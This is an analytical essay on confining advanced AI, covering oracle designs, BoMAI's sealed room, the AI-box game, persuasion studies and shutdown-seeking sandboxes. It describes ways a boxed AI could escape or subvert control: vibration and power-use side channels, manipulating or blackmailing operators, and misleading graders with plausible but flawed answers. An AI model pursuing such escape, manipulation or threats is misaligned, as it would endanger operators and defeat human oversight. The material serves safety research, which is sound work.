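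A low-bandwidth oracle is a fairly heavy form of containment. Babcock and colleagues expect researchers in a competitive race to reject heavy containment because it would make them fall behind. This is a serious practical objection to short answer lists, since the researchers under the most pressure to skip them may also have the most capable systems.

Light containment has the opposite weakness. Babcock and colleagues found that every major sandboxing and virtualisation product they examined had a critical flaw at some point in the previous two years, so they recommend several layers that work in different ways. If each of three layers had a 10% chance of containing a flaw the AI could exploit, and the flaws were independent, the chance of all three failing would be 0.1%. If the flaws came from a component that all three layers shared, the chance could be as high as 10%.

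Disconnecting the computer from the internet, known as airgapping, isn't enough by itself. An AI on an isolated machine might still falsify its test results, disable the monitoring or alter the hardware. Babcock and colleagues suggest tripwires, which shut the AI down if, for example, it modifies its own program. The AI should not be able to see how the tripwires work. Tripwires also need to avoid false alarms, or developers may start to ignore them.

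Keeping information from the AI is harder. Books on psychology or computer security could help it manipulate people or break out, but an AI meant to learn what people value needs to learn about people. Babcock and colleagues expect this conflict to make hiding information less effective. They also warn that a message might reach someone who doesn't understand the danger of a simple action, such as plugging something in.

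### BoMAI's room

BoMAI needs stronger walls than an ordinary sandbox, because its safety argument requires that the outside world cannot affect its rewards until the last one is final. Cohen and colleagues sketch a room they believe a large company or a nation could afford.

The operator sits in a glass box surrounded by a near-vacuum. A concrete box encloses both, followed by another near-vacuum and a second concrete box with a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves. Each layer has an airtight door. The computer is in the inner wall of the inner concrete box, so the operator can see the screen but cannot reach the machine. The operator types replies and rewards by blocking laser beams that shine through the glass.

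Sensors measure the pressure in both near-vacuums. If it rises, for example because someone has broken the glass, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole structure with the operator inside. Cohen and colleagues consider the operator's job much less dangerous than being a coal miner or an astronaut. To leave safely, the operator blocks a separate beam, which ends the episode, disarms the explosives, fills the near-vacuums with air and unlocks the doors.

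The argument that this room works rests on three physical assumptions:

- Information can travel only through vibrations and other waves in matter, pieces of matter, light or gravitational waves.
- The operator cannot start a nuclear reaction using only a human body and clothes.
- The operator cannot control the release of any particles with mass that pass through glass.

Cohen and colleagues argue that engineers could limit the operator to some chosen number of bits per episode. Matter could get through only by breaking the glass, which would set off the explosives. The Faraday cage blocks electromagnetic signals at the relevant frequencies, and gravitational waves from a moving person are far too weak to detect. In theory, someone outside could follow the operator's movements by detecting the neutrinos that a human body blocks, but a typical person blocks only one every few years.

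Vibration is the hardest to stop. Sound barely travels through a near-vacuum, but unless the room is in orbit, something solid must support the glass box. An operator could send a signal through this support by tapping on the floor. Cohen and colleagues note that very low frequencies are too slow to carry much information during an episode, while very high ones need more energy than a person can produce. Engineers therefore only have to deal with the frequencies in between.

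Cohen and colleagues propose weakening the vibrations within that range and then masking what remains with random noise. One way to weaken them is to detect each vibration and produce an opposite one further along the support, as noise-cancelling headphones do. They leave the detailed engineering unsolved.

A standard formula from information theory shows what the noise would achieve. If $B$ is the width of the frequency range and $S/N$ is the power of the signal divided by that of the noise, the channel can carry at most

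$$C=B\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{S}{N}\right)$$

bits per second. With a range of 1,000 hertz and noise a million times as powerful as the signal, that is about 0.0014 bits per second, or 5 bits an hour. Making the signal ten times weaker cuts the leak to about half a bit an hour, but never to zero. The designers therefore face the same question as those who write an answer list, which is how few bits are few enough.

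BoMAI would find it hard to benefit from a leaked message, because anyone who broke into the room to change its rewards would set off the explosives. A leak of a few bits is therefore less worrying than it would be if outsiders could reach the computer freely.

The physical argument covers only what the operator can send, but the computer could also send signals. Babcock and colleagues warn that an AI might adjust its calculations so that its power consumption carries a message. Running the computer on batteries inside the inner concrete box would close that channel until the batteries needed replacing.

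The sealed walls delay the release of information but don't reduce how much gets out. Ten messages of 100 characters could carry about 4,800 bits, compared with 10 bits for one answer chosen from a list of 1,024. The operator can take all of that information outside as soon as the doors open.

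## The operator as a channel

When the doors of BoMAI's room open, the operator leaves with everything the agent wrote. Suppose a cancer researcher has spent the session asking for a treatment plan, and the agent has persuaded the researcher to give a weak plan a high reward. The researcher may then try the plan on hospital patients and harm them, though the agent neither sought that harm nor tried to avoid it. The sealed room doesn't make the agent truthful or stop the operator from acting on what the agent wrote.

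### Convincing answers and correct answers

BoMAI's reward depends on the operator's approval, so correctness increases the reward only to the extent that the operator can recognise it, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the operator gives a correct proof a reward of 0.6 because it is hard to follow. A smoother proof with a hidden flaw gets 0.9 if the operator misses the flaw and 0 otherwise. The flawed proof gets a higher reward on average if the operator catches such flaws less than a third of the time.

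In Wei Dai's example of how this could hurt someone, a patient should leave for emergency care but the agent says there is no need. A single reward for the whole session would remove the agent's reason to prolong the visit, but a patient who knows no medicine would still reward whichever diagnosis sounded right. Cohen replied, in the discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, that BoMAI can only do tasks that an operator can score without leaving the room. That includes giving plausible-sounding answers to difficult questions, but not giving true ones.

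This is why Wei Dai objected to calling the agent "benign". Cohen used the word for an agent with no goals outside the room. Such an agent could still let the patient die. The intuition behind the word was "not existentially dangerous", but Wei Dai thought even that was too strong, since an operator the agent had manipulated might do great damage after leaving.

Experiments with existing language models show that selecting for persuasion can reduce accuracy. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 people in the UK. In one experiment, a second model predicted which of at least 12 possible replies would change the person's mind most, and the person saw only that reply. For open-source models, selecting only for persuasion in this way made the conversations 2.3 percentage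 points more persuasive and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. When the researchers told a model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive, so the errors look more like a by-product of persuasion than its cause.

Cohen and colleagues reply that deception inside the room is a failure people can learn from, because the agent isn't also trying to seize power. If a convincing proposal turns out to be faulty, a better-informed team can go in to assess the next one. In the following session they ask for the best argument that the new proposal will fail, and the process continues. Cohen expected the operators to become so good at spotting bad reasoning that sound reasoning would be the easiest way to convince them.

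Wei Dai pointed out that BoMAI would write the criticism to sound good too, so the operators would need a criticism of the criticism. If every argument has ten plausible replies, there are 100,000 lines of argument to check after five rounds. Wei Dai also thought people might have so many exploitable weaknesses that practice wouldn't help, and saw no way to find out without a superintelligent AI to test. Paul Christiano worried that anyone relying on answers that merely look good would soon fall behind people with less restricted AI advisers.

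Cohen's method suits questions whose answers can be tested fairly quickly. A drug trial can expose a bad treatment plan, and the researcher can return to BoMAI with the result. Cohen also said he would ask BoMAI how to build a safe AI that lacks BoMAI's limits. A mistake in that answer might be discovered only after someone had built the AI, when it could be too late for another session.

### Side effects after the door opens

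BoMAI is useful only if operators carry its ideas out of the room and act on them. Cohen accepted that this makes it impossible to rule out harmful side effects, since the purpose of running BoMAI is to produce side effects. Wei Dai described one that could be very serious. BoMAI might earn high rewards by converting the operator to a world view in which the AI deserves generosity, or by giving a series of answers that feel extremely insightful. The operator might then want to spread these ideas, and they might catch on. Wei Dai thought there was a more than 90% chance that hypnosis or something like it would be BoMAI's best strategy if sessions and answers were long enough.

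Cohen found it plausible that operators would become devoted to BoMAI but doubted that this would lead to disaster, because most people with an unusual devotion can't take over the world and BoMAI has no incentive to teach them how. He argued more generally that extreme outcomes are likely when something is optimising for them but otherwise unlikely.

Wei Dai was less worried about a takeover than about persuasive bad ideas that could stop humanity from ever solving important moral and philosophical problems. Cohen answered that such an idea would have to be both extremely contagious and extremely harmful, and he thought that not even Christianity met either condition. He drew a comparison with the first nuclear reaction, when people were right to ask whether the unprecedented heat might ignite the atmosphere. He argued that a generally intelligent AI would likewise put people into unprecedented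 states of mind, which deserves investigation but isn't in itself evidence of catastrophe.

Cohen's argument about optimisation is good on harm, because BoMAI gains nothing from making an idea harmful. It is weaker on contagion, because BoMAI does gain from making an idea persuasive, and persuasive ideas tend to spread. If each convert convinces 0.8 other people on average, the idea reaches about five people, including the operator, and then dies out. If each convert convinces 1.2, it reaches more than 50,000 people after 50 rounds of retelling. BoMAI gets the same reward in both cases, so it has no incentive to avoid the second.

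Retelling probably weakens an idea, though. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a conversation with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by one. The operator's friends would hear the idea from the operator, and BoMAI couldn't answer their objections.

Cohen also suggested dividing the room in two, so that a second operator could watch the first for signs of hypnosis and end the episode. If this failed, the designers could try something else. Wei Dai thought that repeated repairs might make matters worse. If each new form of manipulation had a 1% chance of being catastrophic, giving up on the design after the first would carry a 1% risk, while blocking each form and trying again 50 times would carry a risk of about 39%. Cohen wasn't persuaded, since nothing pushes BoMAI towards the catastrophic forms, and they left the question open. Wei Dai suggested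 that shorter answers and fewer exchanges would make the system safer, which is the reasoning behind low-bandwidth oracles.

### Blackmail

An agent that doesn't care about the outside world can still threaten to damage it. Cohen and colleagues consider a BoMAI that demands high rewards and threatens to cause damage outside if it doesn't get them. Even if the operator gave in, the agent would have no incentive to call off the damage.

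They give two reasons why they think this is not extremely dangerous. The threat is hard to believe because BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, whether or not the operator knows it, so the operator could prevent the damage by doing nothing after leaving. They also argue that an existential catastrophe is probably not the most credible threat BoMAI could make.

Doing nothing is a good defence if the operator knows which action would cause the damage. It is harder if the danger might lie in something the operator already planned to do, such as sharing the treatment plan. The operator would then have to discard the session's work and avoid using anything learned from it. A bluff could also earn reward, because the operator loses nothing by typing 1 instead of 0.7 and, if frightened, might do it just in case. A threat against the operator's family would be easier to believe than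 a threat to end the world, and might work better. The second argument therefore limits the likely scale of the harm but doesn't make blackmail less likely.

The button that opens the door is a better defence. Suppose six timesteps remain, honest work earns a reward of 0.7 at each, and a successful threat would raise this to 1. BoMAI gains 1.8 in total if the threat works and loses 4.2 if the operator leaves instead, so a threat is worth making only if the operator would give in more than 70% of the time. If operators always left at the first threat, BoMAI would have a strong reason not to make one once it had learned this.

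### A debate inside the room

Cohen and colleagues propose two variants of BoMAI that are meant to produce correct answers. One uses debate, a method that Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. A person asks a yes-or-no question, and two AI agents argue about it in text. One agent earns reward if the person chooses "yes", and the other if the person chooses "no". The hope is that false arguments are less convincing when an equally capable opponent is trying to expose them.

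In an ordinary debate, either agent could win by gaining enough power to decide the result. Cohen and colleagues would therefore shut both agents in the room with the operator and make both lose if the door opened before the debate ended. Any power an agent gained outside would then come too late to help it win. A losing agent would do no worse if the operator left early, so it might spoil the debate that way, but it couldn't win.

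The door doesn't protect the operator's judgement. Wei Dai imagined a losing agent claiming that its opponent was trying to take over the operator's mind, and that the operator must stop reading the opponent's messages. The operator couldn't ask the opponent for a reply without risking that attack. Cohen suggested that the operator should stop reading but give the accuser only a 25% chance of winning. Wei Dai replied that agents would then benefit from making real attacks, because an attacker would still win 75% of the time when its opponent exposed it.

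Cohen's other answer was to keep reading and make the accuser refute the opponent's messages. This works only if exposing a manipulation is easier than carrying it out. Wei Dai compared the human mind to software with a bug that lets certain inputs take control of the machine. If people had such a bug, any counterargument would come too late. Neither of them had evidence on whether exposing manipulation is easier, and Wei Dai asked whether anyone could test this without putting a person in a room with BoMAI.

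### Rewarding better forecasts

The other variant measures whether a session has improved the operator's understanding. The operator gives no reward. At the end of the episode, the operator reads a description of a possible event and types in a credence $c$, the probability they give to it. The agent's score is

$$\begin{cases}\log c & \text{if the event happens,}\\ \log(1-c) & \text{if it does not.}\end{cases}$$

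This is a proper scoring rule, so the agent does best when the operator's credence matches the agent's own estimate. Suppose the agent thinks an event is 80% likely. Using natural logarithms, its expected score is −0.69 if the operator says 50%, −0.50 if the operator says 80%, and −0.93 if the operator says 99%. In this example, the agent does worse by making the operator overconfident than by leaving them at 50%.

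The event may happen long after the door opens, so the agent must have no reason to interfere with it. The agent reads a log of how earlier events turned out and predicts how the log will continue, without treating future entries as depending on its own actions. It doesn't try to bring events about, because it doesn't believe it can. For the same reason, it would overlook any performative effect of the operator's forecast. The box is still necessary because the operator's credence does depend on the agent's actions. Without the box, the agent could improve its score by seizing power and replacing the operator with a better forecaster.

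In the 2019 discussion, Cohen described an earlier version of this idea and some of its problems. For example, the operator might have to predict whether various compounds will suppress a certain protein. With a poor scoring rule, the agent would tell the operator to answer "no" every time, however plausible the compound, because most compounds fail. An agent asked how to cure cancer might also talk about economics instead if the operator had more to learn there. To prevent this, Cohen suggested choosing events related to the operator's question.

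That remedy depends on the event being hard to guess. The operator sees the event only at the end, so an agent that can't guess it has to teach something generally useful. The easier the event is to guess, the more the agent can just tell the operator which number to type, and the forecast may then be excellent even though the operator understands nothing new. The remedy also doesn't prevent side effects, since a true and useful lesson can still lead to harm once the operator acts on it.

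### The AI-box game

All of these arguments depend on how easily an AI can influence a person through text. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to demonstrate this with a role-playing game in which he played an AI in a private text chat and another person played a gatekeeper who could release it. They had to talk for at least two hours. Yudkowsky had played twice when he published a set of rules in 2002. He had offered to pay the gatekeeper $10 in the first game and $20 in the second if he failed to get out, and he reportedly got out both times.

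Under Yudkowsky's rules, neither player may reveal anything except the outcome unless both agree, and he never published what he said. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether the same approach would work on anyone else. He calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

Other people have played since, with mixed results. Tuxedage reports two victories in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, and *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* is a gatekeeper's account of letting the AI out. In *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating*, the person playing the AI lost to a gatekeeper who found the game uninteresting. Volunteers decide whether to play and whether to write about it, so these reports can't show how often gatekeepers give in.

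The games also test whether a person will release an AI, but BoMAI has no reason to want to be released. The games' rules still resemble the sealed room in one respect, since the gatekeeper has to keep talking and can't consult friends. A commenter on the lost game wrote that they would respond to a real AI by thinking about its arguments overnight and asking other smart people. BoMAI's operator can't do this before deciding the reward, but can do it before acting on anything BoMAI wrote.

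### Measured persuasion

Controlled experiments have measured smaller changes in far more people. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, conversations of about nine minutes with AI models moved opinions by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, about 40% of the change in their opinions remained. Giving the models information about the person added less than one point.

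In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) describe two experiments with 14,779 people in the UK, in which AI models tried to get participants to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The versions of the AI models that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. An operator might therefore leave the room with unchanged opinions but still act differently, and a questionnaire about their beliefs at the door could miss this effect. But signing a petition is easy, and the increase came mainly from people who already supported the cause.

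People seem much harder to influence when they use a chatbot for their own purposes. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. For some, it argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, this stealth group's views had shifted by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation shifted another group's views by 0.36 standard deviations. Four in ten people in the stealth group never saw the subject mentioned, and those who did usually got only a few sentences about it.

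This is fairly reassuring about an oracle that people consult briefly on many subjects, but less so about BoMAI, whose operator has to sit in a room and read everything it writes. That arrangement is much closer to the single long conversation.

Warning people that an AI may try to persuade them can reduce its influence, but only partly. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some of their 3,208 American participants that language models can be instructed to persuade and may present one side of an issue. This warning reduced the change in people's views by about 48%. Telling them which way the model would argue made no significant further difference.

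BoMAI's operators would presumably get much better preparation than a short warning, and an expert checking a proof has firmer grounds for resisting a bad argument than a voter discussing housing policy. But BoMAI could learn from hundreds of sessions with the same operator, whereas most of these experiments measured one short conversation with a stranger. They also used models far less capable than BoMAI is supposed to be. The results show that ordinary people change their views and actions after talking to existing AI, but they don't show how much a more capable system could influence a trained operator.

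In a closer test, specialists would reward a model's answers to questions in their own field before they could check them. Researchers could then count how many highly rewarded answers were wrong, and see which ones the specialists still wanted to act on after a night's sleep and a talk with colleagues.

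## Can confinement count as a safety guarantee?

A safety guarantee is a conclusion that follows from stated assumptions, each of which somebody can check. When an engineer certifies a bridge for 40 tonnes, the rating depends on the strength of the steel and the depth of the foundations, and an inspector can measure both. The conclusions about confined AI mostly follow from their assumptions, so their value as guarantees depends on how well people can check those assumptions.

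Whether confinement counts as a guarantee also depends on what is being guaranteed, and no design comes with a proof that the AI will cause no harm. If its assumptions hold, the counterfactual oracle has no incentive to manipulate its readers, the low-bandwidth oracle cannot output a message that would release it, and BoMAI probably ends up with no use for power outside its room. For the consequence-invariant predictor, the conclusion is that training is unlikely to produce a system that would bring about a harm the designers have named. All four could still give an accurate answer that somebody uses to hurt people.

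### What each design assumes

| Design | Assumption | Can anyone check it? | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual oracle | It cares only about the current episode's reward | Only partly, since a far-sighted oracle can give the same answers in tests | It may write escape messages to help its later copies |
| | It cannot predict or influence the random draw | Yes, with good hardware | It has no reason to make the answers people read accurate |
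| | It cannot manipulate the grader | Yes if the grader only subtracts numbers, but not if it judges text | It may attack the grader, and nobody looks at the hidden answer |
| | It can affect the world only through its answer | Only for channels that people know about | It may get out and change the outcome it has to predict |
| | After an erasure, nobody reads another answer to the same question | Within one organisation, but not worldwide | Forecasts may become self-confirming, and oracles may cooperate |
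| Low-bandwidth oracle | Every answer on the list is harmless | By reading the list, if it is short and people judge it correctly | An approved answer may lead to its release |
| | Each reward is final before the next question, and the oracle cares about no other | The timing, yes; what the oracle cares about, only partly | Several harmless answers may combine into a dangerous one |
| | Information gets out only through the chosen answer | Only for channels that people know about | It may send far more than the list allows |
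| BoMAI | The truth has a positive prior weight | Not directly, though including every computable world makes it plausible | Neither the performance theorem nor the safety theorem applies |
| | Accurate non-benign world-models need more memory than the true one | Experiments can give evidence, but nobody can test every model | It may plan with a model in which outside power earns reward |
| | Nobody tampers with the computer | Partly, by verifying the software and guarding the hardware | The proof no longer describes the system that is running |
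| | No useful information leaves the room during an episode | By physical tests, for known channels | Power outside may pay off before the episode ends |
| Consequence-invariant predictor | Nothing in training rewards consequences | By auditing the training code, but not from the predictor's behaviour | Training may favour predictors that steer events |
| | Dangerous predictors are rare at every level of training loss, and training doesn't multiply them much | A search can refute this but not confirm it | The bound on danger may be too high to reassure anyone |
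| | The ideal predictor is safe behind its guardrail | Designers must check or assume it for each harm and each use | Acceptable answers may add up to serious harm |
| | Nobody has slanted the prior or the data | Partly, by auditing the sources | Even a perfectly trained predictor may lead people towards harm |

People can check procedures and hardware fairly well. An engineer can test a random number generator, and an auditor can confirm that operators settled one reward before asking the next question. Assumptions about what an AI is trying to do are much harder to check. BoMAI's algorithm is myopic by definition, because it counts only the current episode's rewards, but nobody can run that algorithm. Engineers who ran a trained approximation would have to show that training had made it myopic, as they would for a counterfactual oracle.

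Each extra assumption also weakens a guarantee. If a design needs five assumptions and its designers are 95% sure of each, the chance that at least one fails could be as high as 25%. Only better evidence for the assumptions, not a more rigorous proof, would lower that figure.

Even a single assumption can take a lot of work to justify. The predictor's guardrail checks one answer at a time, but many small increases in risk can add up. Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing a total allowance for risk between the answers. If designers accepted a doubling of the odds of a harm over 1,000 answers, and the effects multiplied, each answer could raise the odds by only about 0.07%. The designers would first have to establish how the effects combine, and they would need a predictor accurate enough to detect such a small change.

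### The case for confinement

Armstrong and O'Rourke designed their oracles for the hardest case, a superintelligence, and expect them to work for weaker systems too, down to weak predictors. Their argument covers systems that reason less well better than it covers those that are mistaken about their reward or the world. If an oracle has no reason to send an escape message, making it less intelligent doesn't give it one. But less capable systems also make mistakes. An oracle that has misunderstood its reward might try to escape even though it would gain nothing, and BoMAI may be most dangerous early on, while its world-model is still inaccurate.

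Another argument is that removing an AI's incentive to escape is a stronger safeguard than blocking its escape routes. Suppose an AI has 1,000 ways to escape and its designers find and block 999 of them. An AI that wants to get out will use the last one, but if it has no reason to leave, even the route its designers missed is harmless. Cohen and colleagues therefore argue that BoMAI would keep doing its task even if it were omniscient and knew how to take over.

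Confinement works only if the AI believes it has nothing to gain from tricking people. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) considers an AI whose work people see only after they have shut it down. The AI might still try to trick them into restarting it, because it might suspect that they are looking at its work before the shutdown.

A counterfactual oracle could have the same suspicion. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 in an erasure event, and a successful escape would earn a reward of 1. If erasures happen 1% of the time, an honest answer has an expected reward of 0.008. An escape message has a higher expected reward if the oracle assigns more than about a 0.8% chance to people reading it too early and letting the oracle out in time to collect the reward. If erasures happen 10% of the time, the threshold rises to about 9%. In the ideal model, the erasure rate doesn't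 change the best answer, but a higher rate makes the design much more robust to small suspicions of this kind.

People can learn from BoMAI's wrong answers but may not get a second chance after a takeover, so a guarantee about ambition alone would be valuable even if many of its answers were wrong.

That benefit begins only once BoMAI is unambitious, and the theorem doesn't establish when that will be. Cohen and colleagues reply that an agent doesn't become unambitious by accident. If it almost certainly ends up unambitious, they argue, its whole situation has probably been pushing it in that direction from the start. This argument is suggestive, but it isn't part of the proof.

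### Engineering against a better optimiser

Some readers of Armstrong's proposal objected that it relies on the designers outwitting a superintelligence. If an unrestricted search for the highest-scoring answer would end in disaster, the design is safe only if the engineers have covered every corner case, including any they might not recognise. For example, the best way to score well on a question about share prices might be to alter the machine that records the price.

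One reply was that this describes AI safety as a whole. The critics answered that some designs make an AI less likely to work against people, while others only make it harder for the AI to succeed. Their example was cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI tries to learn what a person wants and help achieve it. They didn't expect it to work in general as formulated, but it does address a cause of conflict. They wanted a similar account of why manipulation happens and how the counterfactual oracle removes the cause.

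Armstrong and O'Rourke do offer such an account. Manipulation benefits the oracle when readers' reactions affect its reward, and the random draw removes that effect. The objection still applies to whatever the reward does depend on. In an erasure event, the share-price episode lasts three months, so an oracle that had escaped through a software flaw could spend that time moving the price towards its forecast. Even a perfectly myopic oracle would gain from this, so the design still needs a good box.

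The design leaves engineers with less to protect, though. They have to protect one computer, one grader and one source of data, rather than every reader from every possible message. This is much easier if the grader is simple. With BoMAI, engineers have to guard against what the agent does inside the room, where it would still gain by breaking into its own computer or misleading the operator.

### What the halting problem rules out

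In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) argue that containment is impossible in principle, even if people could specify perfectly what counts as harm. They model a superintelligent machine as a program $R$ that receives information $D$ about the state of the world and acts according to its output. To contain $R$, a control program would have to stop it whenever it would harm people and let it run otherwise. The control program would therefore need a test, $\mathrm{Harm}(R,D)$, that always gives the correct answer in finite time.

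The proof uses the halting problem, which asks whether a program $T$ will ever stop when it runs on an input $I$. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed in the 1930s that no single procedure can answer this correctly for every program and input. Alfonseca and colleagues imagine a program called HaltHarm, which runs $T$ on $I$ and then harms people. The argument has four steps:

1. Running $T$ on $I$ harms nobody, because the calculation has no contact with the outside world.
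2. If $T$ stops, HaltHarm goes on to harm people. If $T$ runs forever, HaltHarm never gets that far.
3. A perfect harm test would therefore also reveal whether $T$ stops:

$$\mathrm{Harm}\big(\mathrm{HaltHarm},(T,I)\big)=\text{yes}\iff T\text{ halts on }I.$$

4. No procedure can do that for every $T$ and $I$, so a perfect harm test cannot exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could simulate any program and would have at least one way to harm people. They conclude that nobody can compute how to contain it.

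The proof rules out a single test that works for every program, but it may still be possible to prove that a particular program is safe. For example, a program that prints "yes" and stops obviously halts, even though no general method can determine whether every program halts. Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of a busy beaver, a very simple program that writes as many symbols as possible before stopping. No general method can identify busy beavers, but researchers can still settle particular cases. When the paper appeared, they didn't know whether about 40 programs with five internal states ever stopped. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled all the remaining five-state cases with a computer-checked proof. It confirmed that any five-state program that stops does so within 47,176,870 steps.

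Designers can also avoid analysing the AI. Suppose they put the low-bandwidth oracle inside a simple program that stops it after an hour, displays its answer if the answer is on the list, and otherwise displays a blank. They can prove that this outer program only ever displays a listed answer or a blank, whatever the oracle does. They don't need to know whether the oracle would ever have stopped on its own.

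Alfonseca and colleagues require the control program to allow everything harmless, but designers could also accept a test that refuses any program it cannot prove safe. Such a test would block some harmless programs but never allow a harmful one. Refusing every program would be safe but useless, so the test's practical value would depend on how many useful programs it allowed.

Alfonseca and colleagues accept that engineers can verify restricted programs, such as those for scheduling trains, but argue that the same restrictions would stop a superintelligence from helping with epidemics, poverty or climate change. This argument about usefulness may be right, but it doesn't follow from the halting problem. They also acknowledge that people run billions of programs without proof of safety and are confident in them for practical purposes, but they are less sure that such confidence would be justified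 for a superintelligence.

Defining harm is a more serious obstacle to a safety proof. The outer program can restrict output to a list of answers without ensuring that those answers are harmless. Bengio and colleagues think that defining harm robustly enough to withstand a capable optimiser would arguably solve the whole alignment problem. Safety proofs for confined designs partly avoid the need for such a definition by establishing something narrower, such as that power outside the room earns no reward.

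The theorem does matter to an operator who asks an oracle for software, because no general test can show whether an arbitrary program is harmless. The operator could instead ask for a program with a proof that it has some specific property, such as never connecting to the internet, and refuse to run any program that lacks such a proof.

### What confinement costs

A guarantee protects people only if developers use the design it covers. In the discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Christiano worried that anyone who relied on BoMAI while others had freer AI advisers would "quickly be left behind". The other designs also have drawbacks, such as losing some answers to erasure or restricting the AI to a short list of answers.

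Cohen argued that BoMAI is basically a standard reinforcement learner with an unusual prior, so its potential is high. A commenter in the same discussion compared its usefulness with the computation it needs. BoMAI's planner checks every possible sequence of actions, which is about $10^{15}$ for a session of 50 yes-or-no choices. The commenter bet that BoMAI wouldn't be smarter than a group of that many people, because they could carry out the same search but would probably find a better use of their effort.

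Companies are giving AI more access to the world. OpenAI launched its personal agents, called Dots, in September 2026 to compete with Meta's Muse (Capelouto, *OpenAI unveils its Muse competitor*, 2026). Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that each Dot has its own cloud computer and browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps and keeps working while its user is away. Both companies' agents can access emails, logins and calendars, according to Parvez (2026) in *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*.

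Muse and Dots, AI agents from Meta and OpenAI, book restaurant tables, buy presents and sort email, and some users give them payment details, according to InternetUA's *Meta та OpenAI просувають ШІ-агентів Muse і Dots для повсякденних завдань* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a report in The Verge. Both companies have a commercial reason to extend the agents' access, because they hope users will be less likely to leave if the agents are connected to other services. Meta also offers Muse for free and has promoted it on Instagram.

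An oracle can only produce an answer, and a person must decide whether to act on it. A Dot acts on its own and asks for approval only before sensitive actions. If an agent took 200 actions a day and asked about 5% of them, its user would review ten and the other 190 would go ahead without review. Developers can therefore sell a product by removing the restriction that defines an oracle. This doesn't show that the agents are dangerous, and they are far from the arbitrarily capable oracle that Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine.

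The spread of such agents also undermines one of the assumptions in the table. A counterfactual oracle's hidden forecast is supposed to describe a world where nobody has read an AI's answer to the question. If millions of people ask their agents about the same share price, erasing one oracle's answer no longer creates that world. BoMAI's safety theorem is less vulnerable, because AIs outside a properly sealed room can't affect BoMAI's reward during an episode.

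People who defend research on oracles don't expect oracles to replace agents. Bengio and colleagues think an honest predictor would be useful for forecasting, scientific work, suggesting hypotheses and checking what agents propose to do. For example, it could estimate the risk of a payment before an agent makes it. They argue, but haven't tested, that such a predictor could in principle match an ordinary language model at predicting text with the same data and computing power, because labelling each source adds information and removes none.

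Withholding an oracle's answer is usually safe, but if a predictor were used as a guardrail for an agent, blocking an action could cause harm by stopping the agent halfway through a task. For example, if the agent has cancelled a family's insurance and the guardrail then blocks the new policy, the family has no cover. Bengio and colleagues say an agent would therefore need a cautious default action, which designers would have to choose for each kind of task.

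Confinement makes most sense when a mistake would do much more harm than a delay. A government deciding whether to approve a new vaccine might accept waiting a week for a confined system's advice, but someone booking a restaurant table would not. Armstrong and O'Rourke hope that work on oracles will lead to safety measures for AIs that can do more than answer questions.

### A sandbox the AI wants to leave

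Conitzer proposes confining an AI whose main goal is to get itself shut down, and which would help people only if it couldn't manage that. Most other goals give an AI a reason to resist being switched off, but this AI would switch itself off as soon as it was capable enough. Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson explored a similar idea earlier.

The AI would run inside two sandboxes, one within the other. The outer one is as strong as possible, while the inner one is deliberately weak and contains the AI only until it breaks out and finds a button that immediately shuts it down. Designers try to ensure that any dangerous ability would also let the AI escape the inner sandbox. They could detect an AI that had gained unrestricted access to the web by setting up a public website and shutting the AI down as soon as anyone visited it. They could detect one that could manipulate people by setting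 puzzles about what others are thinking, which should be easier to solve than manipulating people.

The AI still communicates with people through a restricted channel, so it could influence its operator just as an oracle could. Conitzer answers that if the AI can manipulate people but can't reach the button, the inner sandbox is too strong.

Conitzer describes an AI's abilities by a list of scores and sets out what would have to be true for the plan to work. Suppose an AI becomes dangerous when it scores 8 for hacking and 8 for persuasion, and scores of 4 and 4 are enough to leave the inner sandbox. The plan then requires that:

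- any AI with scores of at least 4 and 4 can get out of the inner sandbox;
- developers fully test an AI in between, scoring perhaps 6 and 5, before they try anything stronger;
- that AI leaves the inner sandbox and presses the button at once;
- developers then stop building stronger AIs.

If the same holds for every dangerous combination of abilities, developers never create a dangerous AI, because a weaker one always shuts itself down first and the developers stop there. Conitzer calls these assumptions "rather strong" and uses them mainly to show what could go wrong. Developers might overlook a dangerous ability, or a new AI might jump from 3 and 3 straight to 8 and 8. The AI might also delay its shutdown to finish its other task, or shut itself down in a destructive way. If it treated its choices as shared with similar AIs, it might first act in the outside world to help them shut down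 too.

An AI that found a way to switch itself off could also cause trouble, because people might have depended on it for years by then. Conitzer therefore prefers puzzles that an AI either solves immediately or never solves.

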